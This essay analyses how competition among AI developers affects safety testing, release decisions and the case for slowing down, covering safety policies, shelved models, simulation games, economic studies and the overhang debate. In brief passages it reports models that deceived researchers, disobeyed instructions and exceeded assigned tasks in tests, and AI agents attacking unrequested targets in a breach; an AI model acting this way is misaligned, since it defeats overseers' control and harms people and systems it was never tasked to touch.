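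OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date, and had invited employees to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the paper. A spokeswoman said the company had not cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

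In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper attributed the change to pressure to release quickly and keep a competitive edge. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. The Decoder noted that OpenAI published a new version of its safety policy a few days after the report.

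Automation is a reasonable but partial defence of shorter testing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes automated tests for every major model, meant to suit "a faster cadence of model deployment", and slower investigations by experts when the company's safety advisers want more evidence. A shorter test is not necessarily worse if a program can do in an afternoon what used to take a team a month. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing, and a review lasting a few days would miss anything that takes people that long to find.

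All three newspapers relied heavily on people who had a reason to complain, and the companies disputed the most damaging claims. But the reports agree with each other, and they come from different newsrooms and cover two companies. To confirm the pattern, researchers would need to compare the dates of rivals' launches with records of how many people tested each model and for how long, but developers do not routinely publish such records.

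### Policies that refer to rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both mention competitors in their safety policies. These policies are more reliable evidence than anonymous reports because anyone can check the wording, but they describe what a company might do rather than what it has done.

OpenAI's framework concerns models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research itself. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. Under the section on "marginal risk", OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in an area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released such a model without comparable safeguards.

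OpenAI may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI's announcement of the policy summarised the clause as "we may adjust our requirements" before listing the conditions. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line, including from Tegmark.

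The reasoning behind the clause makes sense for misuse. If a rival is already selling a model that helps people build weapons, criminals will use that one, so strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm than before. The reasoning makes much less sense for a model that might pursue goals of its own, because a second uncontrolled AI is dangerous even if another already exists. The condition about overall risk might stop OpenAI from using the clause in that case, but OpenAI itself would decide whether its model met the condition.

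OpenAI says it included the requirement to keep its safeguards above the rival's level "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". But this minimum depends on how strong the rival's safeguards are. If every developer adopted the same clause, a single careless company could allow all the others to lower their safeguards almost to its level.

Under a less noticed part of the framework, OpenAI's advisory group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. This covers what other companies have released and how well they have protected it. The three conditions do not apply here, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence an ordinary release decision without any public announcement.

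Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its safety policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version defined levels of capability and the protections each would require, and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not provide them. This commitment applied regardless of what other companies did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

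An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that have helped double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
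| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The appendix contains no commitment for the case where a close rival has weak safeguards, which is what people usually mean by an AI race. Anthropic writes only that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the table does not cover. This fits the 2013 model, in which only a leader far enough ahead chooses to be completely safe.

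Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The commentator thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it has broken its commitments.

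But competition was not Anthropic's only reason for loosening its commitment. Its explanation of the new version (Anthropic, 2026) also cites a political climate hostile to regulation and tests too ambiguous to show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Some of the protections may also have been impossible for any single company to achieve. Anthropic quotes a report by the research organisation RAND, which says the highest standard for guarding a model against theft is "currently not possible". Anthropic also concedes in the policy that the situation it was rewritten for, in which one developer pauses while less careful ones move ahead, "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to what it expected rivals to do.

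The same explanation contains the main evidence for a race to the top. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and it says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. Some companies also introduced filters like Anthropic's to block questions about biological weapons. Anthropic's example probably helped, but governments were also pressing for such measures. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies.

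### Models held back

Competition does not always make a company release a model as soon as it could sell it. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at hacking. It gave Mythos only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Two months later Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

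The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), estimated that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. A company that far ahead can wait two months and keep its lead, so Anthropic's delay fits the race models quite well. But it does rule out the cruder idea that a developer must release a model as soon as it has one.

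OpenAI's restraint later that year is harder to explain by a comfortable lead. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability in its coming model Astra. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to Gonzales's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), it also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

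On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the stronger safeguards this required. OpenAI launched the model that month. For a model with Critical hacking ability, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The slowdown lasted less than a month. That may have been long enough to specify the safeguards, but OpenAI made that judgement itself while it had a product waiting to launch.

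Then, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Google announced Gemini 4 two days after OpenAI's confirmation. OpenAI cancelled a finished or nearly finished model despite having two strong competitors, which is the best counterexample to the claim that a close race overrides safety.

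OpenAI still gave up fairly little. It had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, and it had GPT-6.2 Astra ready by mid-November. A model that lies and ignores instructions is also a bad product. OpenAI had another reason to be careful, because two of its models had played a part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, as Fortune (2026) reported. A second incident could have driven away customers and led to lawsuits.

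Siegler mentions more cynical explanations for the pause that summer. The companies may have been short of compute, or may have wanted to slow their spending before going public. Outsiders find restraint as hard to interpret as haste, because they see a date move and have to guess why.

### Games and experiments

Researchers can control the conditions of a race by simulating it in a game. The largest collection of such games comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which teams act as the American and Chinese governments and as technology companies such as Microsoft or Tencent. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects, without knowing the other teams' choices. Teams can keep their moves secret, and a facilitator decides the outcomes.

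*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 simulation games played between September 2020 and July 2024. When all research was public, a race between the companies "almost always" developed. Companies pursuing the most advanced AI tended to ignore safety until the very end, or tried to get governments to pay for it. They also spent much time telling governments how important safety was. A few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one team with substantial research resources then cheated.

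Players postponed safety even though many of them knew the subject well. At least 39 of the games included people who worked on AI or its governance, or were training to, and AI companies arranged four of them.

The games are weak evidence, though, that real companies would race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments took early action, and the rules specify how a team wins, so the race was partly an assumption. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators who had helped create the game and who co-wrote the paper. They had written reports for only 17 of the 43 games, and the paper gives impressions such as "usually" and "in quite a few games" instead of counts.

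The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han has proper data, but every volunteer had a rival. It can therefore show how people behave during a race, but not whether the race made them reckless.

The payoffs also pushed players hard towards unsafe choices. In each round, an unsafe move earned 2.4 points against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, while a safe move earned 1 and 0.6 respectively. The player who got furthest won another 100 points, and only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback. Unsafe moves were common even in the group with a maximum risk of 90 per cent. Players who began with an unsafe move tended to make more of them later, although this result was marginally significant in the fullest version of the analysis.

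Older experiments on contests do vary the competition. In Fernández Domingos and Han's summary, people often take more risk when it improves their position relative to others, when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes more of the prize. The size of the effect depends on the rules and on how a player did in earlier rounds. The last-placed developer in a winner-takes-all race should therefore be the most tempted to take risks. But the players in these experiments are volunteers competing for small sums. A company has lawyers and a board, as well as a reputation to protect, so it may behave differently.

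### What economists have measured

Economists who have studied competition in many industries do not find that more of it always means more innovation. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues compared 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation was highest at a moderate level of competition and lower on either side.

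Their explanation depends on how close the companies are. When two companies with equally good technology compete fiercely, both earn very little, so each has a strong reason to get ahead. Economists call this escaping competition. A company that is far behind has less reason to try to catch up, because fierce competition would take away most of the profit from doing so. As competition increases, the first effect is stronger initially, and innovation rises. With still more competition, more industries have a clear leader and a discouraged follower, and innovation falls.

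A laboratory experiment by Aghion and colleagues (2018) supports this explanation. Players who were level with their opponent invested more in research when competition was fiercer. Players who were behind invested less, but only when the game was short. However, Aamir Hashmi (2013) repeated the original analysis with American data and found that innovation declined slightly as competition increased, with no upside-down U.

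The leading AI developers are close together and often overtake one another, so they look like the companies that speed up under competition. The theory predicts that a company far behind will give up. Microsoft and Amazon fit that prediction because they are comfortable with others leading, but Google didn't give up. The evidence also comes from the patents of British companies before 1994. Those companies were very different from AI laboratories whose investors will pay for years of losses, and patents don't measure how fast a company releases products or how well it tests them.

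Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025) examines both speed and quality in structural biology. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and deposit the results in a shared database that grades each structure on objective measures of quality. The scientists who publish a structure first get most of the credit. Hill and Stein found that the most promising proteins attracted more competitors, and that scientists finished these projects sooner but did lower-quality work.

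Important proteins might simply be harder to do well, so Hill and Stein also looked at scientists in large publicly funded projects, whose careers depended less on publishing first. Among these scientists, the link between a protein's promise and poor quality was much weaker. This is better evidence than anything available on AI companies, because it includes people doing the same work with less reason to race. However, it concerns scientific quality rather than safety. Scientists can redo a poor protein structure, but developers might not get a second attempt after building a dangerous AI.

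### Rivalry, or something else?

No comparison of this kind exists for frontier AI. Every leading developer has rivals, and all of them have been getting faster while several other things changed.

Falling costs could also explain why developers release models more often. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. Even a monopolist would release better models more often if they became so much cheaper to make. The technology has also changed. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI attributes its more frequent releases to advances in "reasoning" models, which can gain new abilities with less training than before. OpenAI had a commercial interest in giving a technical reason instead of a competitive one, but the reason is real and would apply to a company without rivals.

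Customers and investors want new models too. A company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres needs revenue soon, whatever its competitors are doing. And some people in these companies want to find out what the next model can do.

Statistical methods would only partly isolate the effect of competition. If several companies release models in the same month, they may be responding to each other, or they may all have received the same new chips or read the same research. Controlling for pressure from investors would also remove part of the effect of competition, because investors press a company harder when a competitor pulls ahead. Controlling for falling costs would have the same problem, since companies cut costs partly to undercut one another.

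The cause is easiest to identify in short episodes, such as Google's ten weeks after ChatGPT, because one thing changed suddenly and most others did not. These episodes show that a rival's launch can change a company's plans within weeks, but they show little about whether a single company working alone would have reached the models of 2026 in 2027 or in 2035.

The only evidence that competition makes developers hurry comes from models. In Gan's main example, removing competition between laboratories closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. The share is smaller if the calculation first makes each laboratory count the whole danger instead of only its own part. Both results depend on how much Gan assumed competition speeds laboratories up.

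How much of developers' hurry comes from competition matters to anyone who wants rivals to slow down together. An agreement can remove a company's fear of being overtaken, but not the pressure from loans and customers, or its curiosity. A company hurrying mainly because of those would still have a reason to break the agreement.

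## How can the same race be an argument for slowing down and against it?

People who argue against slowing down are usually asking what one careful developer should do, while people who argue for it are usually asking what all the developers should do together. One can therefore accept most of both arguments, as Anthropic did in June 2026. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, it wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation that is missing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to agree.

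### The two arguments

The argument against slowing down runs roughly as follows:

1. How dangerous AI turns out to be depends on how carefully the leading developers build it.
2. If a careful developer stops, less careful ones overtake it, and it loses its influence over them.
3. The others carry on, so dangerous AI arrives at almost the same date.
4. Chips and methods keep improving in the meantime, so capability may jump when the pause ends.
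5. A careful developer should therefore keep going.

The argument for slowing down starts from the same rivalry:

1. The faster AI advances, the less time there is to make it safe, and a disaster would hurt every developer.
2. Each developer would prefer a slower pace if the others kept to it.
3. Each goes fast anyway, because it expects the others to.
4. Rules or agreements can change that expectation.
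5. People would use the extra time to make AI safer.
6. Developers and governments should therefore arrange to slow down together.

Losing the lead is an argument only against stopping alone. The arguments for and against slowing down conflict directly over the jump in capability, because chips could pile up even if everyone paused. They also conflict over whether anyone would do much with the extra time.

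Both arguments are older than the 2023 letter. In December 2022 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, published *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a long reply to people who feared AI but had dismissed the idea of slowing it down. According to Grace, one of them, the blogger Scott Alexander, worried that public criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, and that reckless ones would develop advanced AI first.

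Grace thinks people overestimate the pressure to develop a valuable technology. She lists about ten technologies that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries barely pursue human cloning, and they never needed an explicit agreement to stop each other.

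These cases are good evidence that profitable technologies don't always get built as fast as possible. They are weaker evidence about what happens in a race, because hardly anyone thought that coming second in cloning would be a disaster.

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) doubts that the world could ever establish the kind of global pause that advocates want. She would oppose such a pause even if it were possible, because she thinks the institutions needed to enforce it would increase the risk of a permanent global tyranny.

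### Would developers really prefer to go slower?

Many people at AI developers support slowing down or preparing to do so. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing down in case it becomes necessary, according to Fortune (2026). When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Altman and Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said he favours both voluntary slowing and binding rules that might cover every company.

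In a personal post that month, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He added that the more senior the employee, the more worried they are.

But it is easy for a developer to say it would slow down if everyone else did, at least until somebody offers it that deal. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei was very concerned about all this, but not enough to delay Anthropic's public offering, in which the company reportedly hoped for a valuation of almost $2 trillion. Karpf concludes that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. That is a strong objection to voluntary agreements, but it strengthens the case for rules.

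Whether a developer would keep to a slower pace should also depend on how dangerous it thinks AI is. Grace illustrates this with a simple game in which two sides each decide whether to build a weapon. In an ordinary arms race, a side loses one unit by building, and a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other. In what she calls the suicide race, building still uses up one unit, but if either side builds, everyone is destroyed, so each side loses ten units and there is nothing left to take. She then averages the two to get a race with a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

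| Payoff to one side | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build, no chance of disaster | 9 | −1 |
| Build, 50 per cent chance of disaster | −1 | −6 |
| Build, disaster certain | −11 | −11 |

If there is no chance of disaster, each side should build regardless of what the other does. If disaster is certain, neither side should build, even if its rival does. If the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, each side should do what it expects the other to do, as in the stag hunt.

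With the same payoffs, a side would want to build even if its rival held back, as long as the chance of disaster was below 45 per cent. Few people who work on AI think the chance is as high as that. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10 per cent. If developers believed the chance was around 10 per cent, then with these payoffs they would not prefer a slower pace, so they would sign the agreement and cheat.

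The result is very different if extinction is much worse than losing the race. In the table each counts as a loss of ten units, and Grace says she made the numbers up. If extinction counts as a loss of a hundred units and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls from 45 per cent to about 8, so someone with Hubinger's estimate would hold back as long as the rival did. Developers who say they would slow down together are therefore much more believable if they think of defeat as a business loss than if they think of it as something close to the end of the world.

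Grace (2023) adds in a later essay, *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, that one side in an ordinary arms race can at least pull ahead and win, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself.

### How much does one company's halt slow the field?

Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, both improve at the same rate, and A would reach some dangerous capability in a year. If A stops for six months, B gets there first, in month 15. The capability arrives three months later than it would have, and A is now three months behind B. However long A stops, it delays the capability by at most three months, the length of its lead. If B stops instead, the capability isn't delayed, because A still reaches it first.

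This is the main argument against stopping alone, and it is sound but limited. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, made the same point in a passage that Grace quotes. He wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

But the example leaves out how one developer's work affects another's. A company that stops no longer publishes methods for rivals to copy or launches products that alarm them. As the economic models showed, rivals may then slow down too, though perhaps only partly, which would give the world more time than A's lead alone.

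The halts of summer 2026 were too short and partial to settle the matter. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

Anthropic first responded that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. Axios commented in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), "But neither is stopping." Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own (Fortune, 2026).

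Both companies stopped some of their work that summer, so nobody can say what either halt would have done by itself. OpenAI still launched Astra in September, having begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August. A developer can evidently interrupt part of its training for a few weeks without dropping out of the race.

Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario that Gan used. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates the effect of a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In his group's forecasting model, dangerous capabilities arrive only two to three days later if other research continues, though he thinks this slightly underestimates the delay.

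A shorter wait before using each new model for AI research would delay progress more than stopping one big training run. If developers waited 14 days each time throughout the period of rapid progress, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and would be able to do almost all white-collar work about four weeks later. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and they come from a forecasting model whose builders expect AI research to speed itself up. If they are right, stopping one big training run achieves little while researchers and their AI assistants carry on with everything else.

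### Does leading make rivals safer, or only faster?

A careful developer has a better reason to keep going if it can make its rivals more careful. Amodei's "race to the top" argument is that Anthropic does this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives three ways it can work: other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, they may copy its responsible practices to compete for talented staff, and detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry. He says this is different from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

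Amodei says some candidates join Anthropic because it is known for a responsible practice, which he calls X. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because nobody has to organise it and people therefore underestimate it.

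This could well work for a practice that a rival can copy easily, such as publishing a report on a model's risks. It is less likely to work for slowing down, because a company that copies a slower schedule loses time and customers, and the recruits it gains would have to be worth more than both. The evidence is also thin, because it comes from a chief executive's recollections in explaining why his company's strategy was right.

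Amodei says a leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension, and has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

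In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) uses both of Dario Amodei's admissions against him. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and a "race to the top" on safety standards, and draws its rivals into both. He thinks that even Anthropic's safety standards are badly inadequate. If so, a rival that matches them has sped up and still doesn't have enough protection. And if Anthropic can also raise its rivals' standards from second place, it doesn't need to lead the race to superintelligence.

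Mowshowitz likes the recruitment effect but worries about false signals. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have to fit in with its culture, so they praise the things it values, and the rival then overestimates how much recruits care about those things. He thinks the results are usually good anyway.

The point about second place is his strongest, but it doesn't fully support his argument. A close second also puts pressure on the leader, as in the 2013 model, where the nearest rival limits how safe the leader can be and still win. To stop speeding up the field, Anthropic would have to fall well behind, and by Amodei's account it would then have less influence. Nobody has measured either effect. The evidence for acceleration is still stronger than the evidence for influence, because it includes cases where a company visibly changed its plans, as Google did in the ten weeks after ChatGPT's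 release.

If several developers each believe they are the most responsible, they all have the same reason to keep going, but at most one of them can be right. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after working there and at OpenAI, wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the dangers but are "locked in a race to get there first". According to Nolan, Coxon said the staff believe that no rival will act as responsibly as they will.

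Grace doubts that it matters so much who wins. If advanced AI is likely to have goals of its own, the good intentions of the people who switch it on make little difference. She thinks people overrate how much it helps to have someone in charge who shares their values, although she admits she would give up a lot to be involved herself. Her friends reply that if a rival is going to build powerful AI anyway, and might use it to permanently lock in worse values, even a small chance of building it first could be worth a great deal.

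To test that reply, she built a spreadsheet in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety. In one example, AI is fairly safe even if nobody aligns it, with a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and another 7 per cent chance of locking in something mediocre. The rival puts all its effort into speed, and would waste 5 per cent of its chances even with a perfectly aligned AI, while the other side would waste none. Half of either side's safety work also helps the other.

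In the model, the better side should put everything into safety and let the rival win, rather than race. In rough terms, if neither side works on safety, things go badly 14 per cent of the time whoever wins. If one side works only on safety, it loses, but its work gets the rival halfway to full safety. If that means the rival's AI is aligned half the time, things go badly in 5 per cent of those cases and 14 per cent of the others, an average of 9.5 per cent.

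The example depends heavily on the rival using half of the safety work. If the rival ignored most of that work, the better side would have more reason to try to win. Grace doesn't trust the models much either, and claims only that the right speed is far from obvious. But the example shows that a careful developer can sometimes influence its rivals more by giving them safety research than by beating them. Rivals can also use the techniques that Anthropic publishes, and publishing them is the part of the race to the top that depends least on being in front.

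### The overhang argument

In this debate, an overhang is the extra capability developers could quickly gain from the chips and methods they already have, if they wanted to and were allowed to. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) illustrates why overhangs are a worry with a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can train with far more compute than before, and capability rises sharply.

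Such a jump would be bad for safety even if AI ended up no more capable than it would have been without the ban. Researchers would have less time to study each new level of capability, and everyone else would have less time to get used to it. If a jump were certain, it might be better not to pause.

*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* found no clear example of overhang in the history of other technologies. In the discussion of the article, a reader brought up a partial one, the naval treaties between the world wars, which limited the weight of warships. The Americans found ways to build better ships within the limits, the British used a loophole, the Italians lied about their ships' weight, and Japan eventually left the treaty. The reader expected AI developers to respond to limits in a similar way, looking for gains wherever the rules let them.

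*Cruxes for overhang* sets out two conditions for a limit on training compute to lead to a jump. The limit has to end suddenly or developers have to find a way round it, and they then have to be able to catch up with where they would have been. If they only resume at the old rate, a one-year pause delays everything by a year. The truth is probably somewhere between catching up fully and not catching up at all, partly because developers learn by doing. A huge training run goes better if the same team did a smaller one the year before.

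This distinction is a problem for the case against slowing down, which relies on both the lost lead and the jump. A company that stops alone loses its lead if developers resume at the old rate, but then there is no jump. If they catch up fully, there may be a jump, but the company quickly gets its lead back. Both dangers can be partly real, but the larger one is, the smaller the other should be.

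A company that stops alone can catch up using chips and ideas that its rivals paid for, but if everyone stops, nobody pays for them on the same scale. The post *Against argument from overhang risk*, written in August 2023, argues that a pause would reduce demand for almost everything that drives progress, including chips, research and new staff. Many of these have to come in sequence, so developers could not make up the lost years in a few months. A pause also gains time outright if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during it.

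A critic commenting on *Against argument from overhang risk* illustrated the opposite view with an imagined three-year pause in which Nvidia released three new generations of graphics cards, each four times as good as the last. A billion dollars would then buy 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much compute. If better methods contributed another factor of 64, and the amount companies were willing to spend doubled each year, the first training run after the pause would effectively be about 32,000 times as large as one before it.

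That figure is much too high. Nvidia's gaming cards have come out roughly every two years, so a fourfold gain per generation means about an eightfold gain in three years. The spending estimate also assumes that companies barred from training large models would become twice as eager each year to pay for one. But even a jump of a few hundredfold would be alarming, so correcting the arithmetic doesn't remove the worry.

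The underlying disagreement is about who buys chips and why. The critic argued that Nvidia would keep improving its products for video games and people would keep paying to use existing AI models. Another commenter thought a ban on only the largest training runs would leave 90 per cent of the overhang problem, because most research and chip purchases would continue. The post's author replied that it would be "kind of crazy" to think Nvidia plans without considering expected demand.

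By 2026 the video-game part of this argument mattered much less, because companies were buying huge numbers of chips to train and run AI models that people pay for. If a pause stops companies from training new models but lets them sell the old ones, sales will continue to pay for chips that could go straight into training when the pause ends, so the overhang could be large. But much of the money comes from investors who expect the next model to be better than the last one. If a pause removes that expectation for years, they may stop paying for new factories, which would make any jump after the pause smaller.

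A 2026 exchange over *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* illustrates this second effect. Leicht, whose article the post criticises, thinks the industry could probably keep existing models running through a pause, but that its present companies and finances would be much less likely to survive. He intends this as an argument against pausing, and it is a serious one. But if a pause bankrupts the companies buying the chips, it is unlikely to produce a sudden jump in AI a few years later. Opponents of a pause will therefore find it hard to argue that it would cause both a financial collapse and a large overhang.

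So the overhang argument is strongest against a short halt in training alone, which is close to what the 2023 letter requested. But chips don't improve much in six months, so the jump afterward would be small. The argument is weak against a long pause that investors expect to last, and weaker still against pacing, where developers never stop, so they have less to catch up on. *Cruxes for overhang* recommends limits that rise gradually instead of ending all at once.

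A commenter on that post raised a different danger. If researchers know they won't get more compute, they may look harder for efficient methods, some of which may also work at scale. When the limit ended, developers would have better methods than if they had never been restricted. The post's author was sceptical because laboratories already have strong reasons to look for such methods. The commenter thought laboratories mostly pursue small, reliable gains and neglect long shots. Few people outside the laboratories could tell who is right.

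Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares reject the overhang argument altogether in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument originally held that change would be gradual if developers always used most of the world's compute for their best AI. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI running on most of the world's chips might soon design much more efficient successors, so a sudden jump could come anyway. They also note that Altman used the argument in 2023 to justify moving fast and then rushed to build far more hardware. That undoes the benefit he claimed, which depended on reaching advanced AI while chips were still scarce, though it doesn't refute the argument itself.

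### Was 2023 too early?

Even people who now want to slow down often think the 2023 letter came at the wrong time. Amodei objects that the models of 2023 were too weak to learn from, an objection that rests on the broader question of what anyone would do with the extra time. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" by comparison. He thinks that if slowing down gained even a year or two before AI reached critical capabilities, alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

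Two developments in 2026 changed his mind about the pace. Around that summer, AI began advancing much faster, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Then, in the Hugging Face incident, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

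Grace described a more general version of the timing objection in 2022. Suppose developers can slow down only by a limited amount, for instance because the leader is only a year ahead. If safety research is more productive when models are more advanced, developers should save the delay for later. She thought this plausible but unproven.

The race is a much stronger argument against a unilateral slowdown than against the pause the letter proposed. A leader that stops alone uses up its lead. If all the leading developers stop together, as the letter asked, none loses ground to the others. They might lose some to developers outside the agreement, but its writers thought six months was too short for those developers to catch up.

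Political willingness to slow down may also be something that can be built up. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that developers and governments have to prepare for cooperation in advance, because it will be too late to start once they need it. Lifland thinks the 14-day waiting period that Anthropic has decided to try is a modest delay, but that it will also give the company practice. An agreement in 2023 could have given developers three years of practice at checking on each other before the models became dangerous.

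People could also have used the pause for more than experiments on models, as the letter's plan for shared rules and regulators showed. Besides research, Grace lists policy work, shifts in international relations and changes in public opinion, which can happen very fast, as in February 2020. She notes that a one-year delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, so people would need to use only a tiny part of that time well. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) repeats some of the letter's questions, such as whether to automate away all jobs or let machines fill the media with propaganda, and people can start debating these without a more advanced model.

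None of this shows that developers and governments would have used the six months well. Most of the work the letter proposed could go ahead without a pause, and some of it did. A pause would have added time and perhaps urgency, but defenders of the letter can't show how much difference either would have made.

Sceptics also point out that the predicted disasters haven't happened. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) notes that three years after the letter, humans are still around and American unemployment is only 4.3 per cent. This is a fair objection to anyone who expected catastrophe by 2026. But the letter gave no date and called for precautions before AI became uncontrollable, so the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that they were unnecessary.

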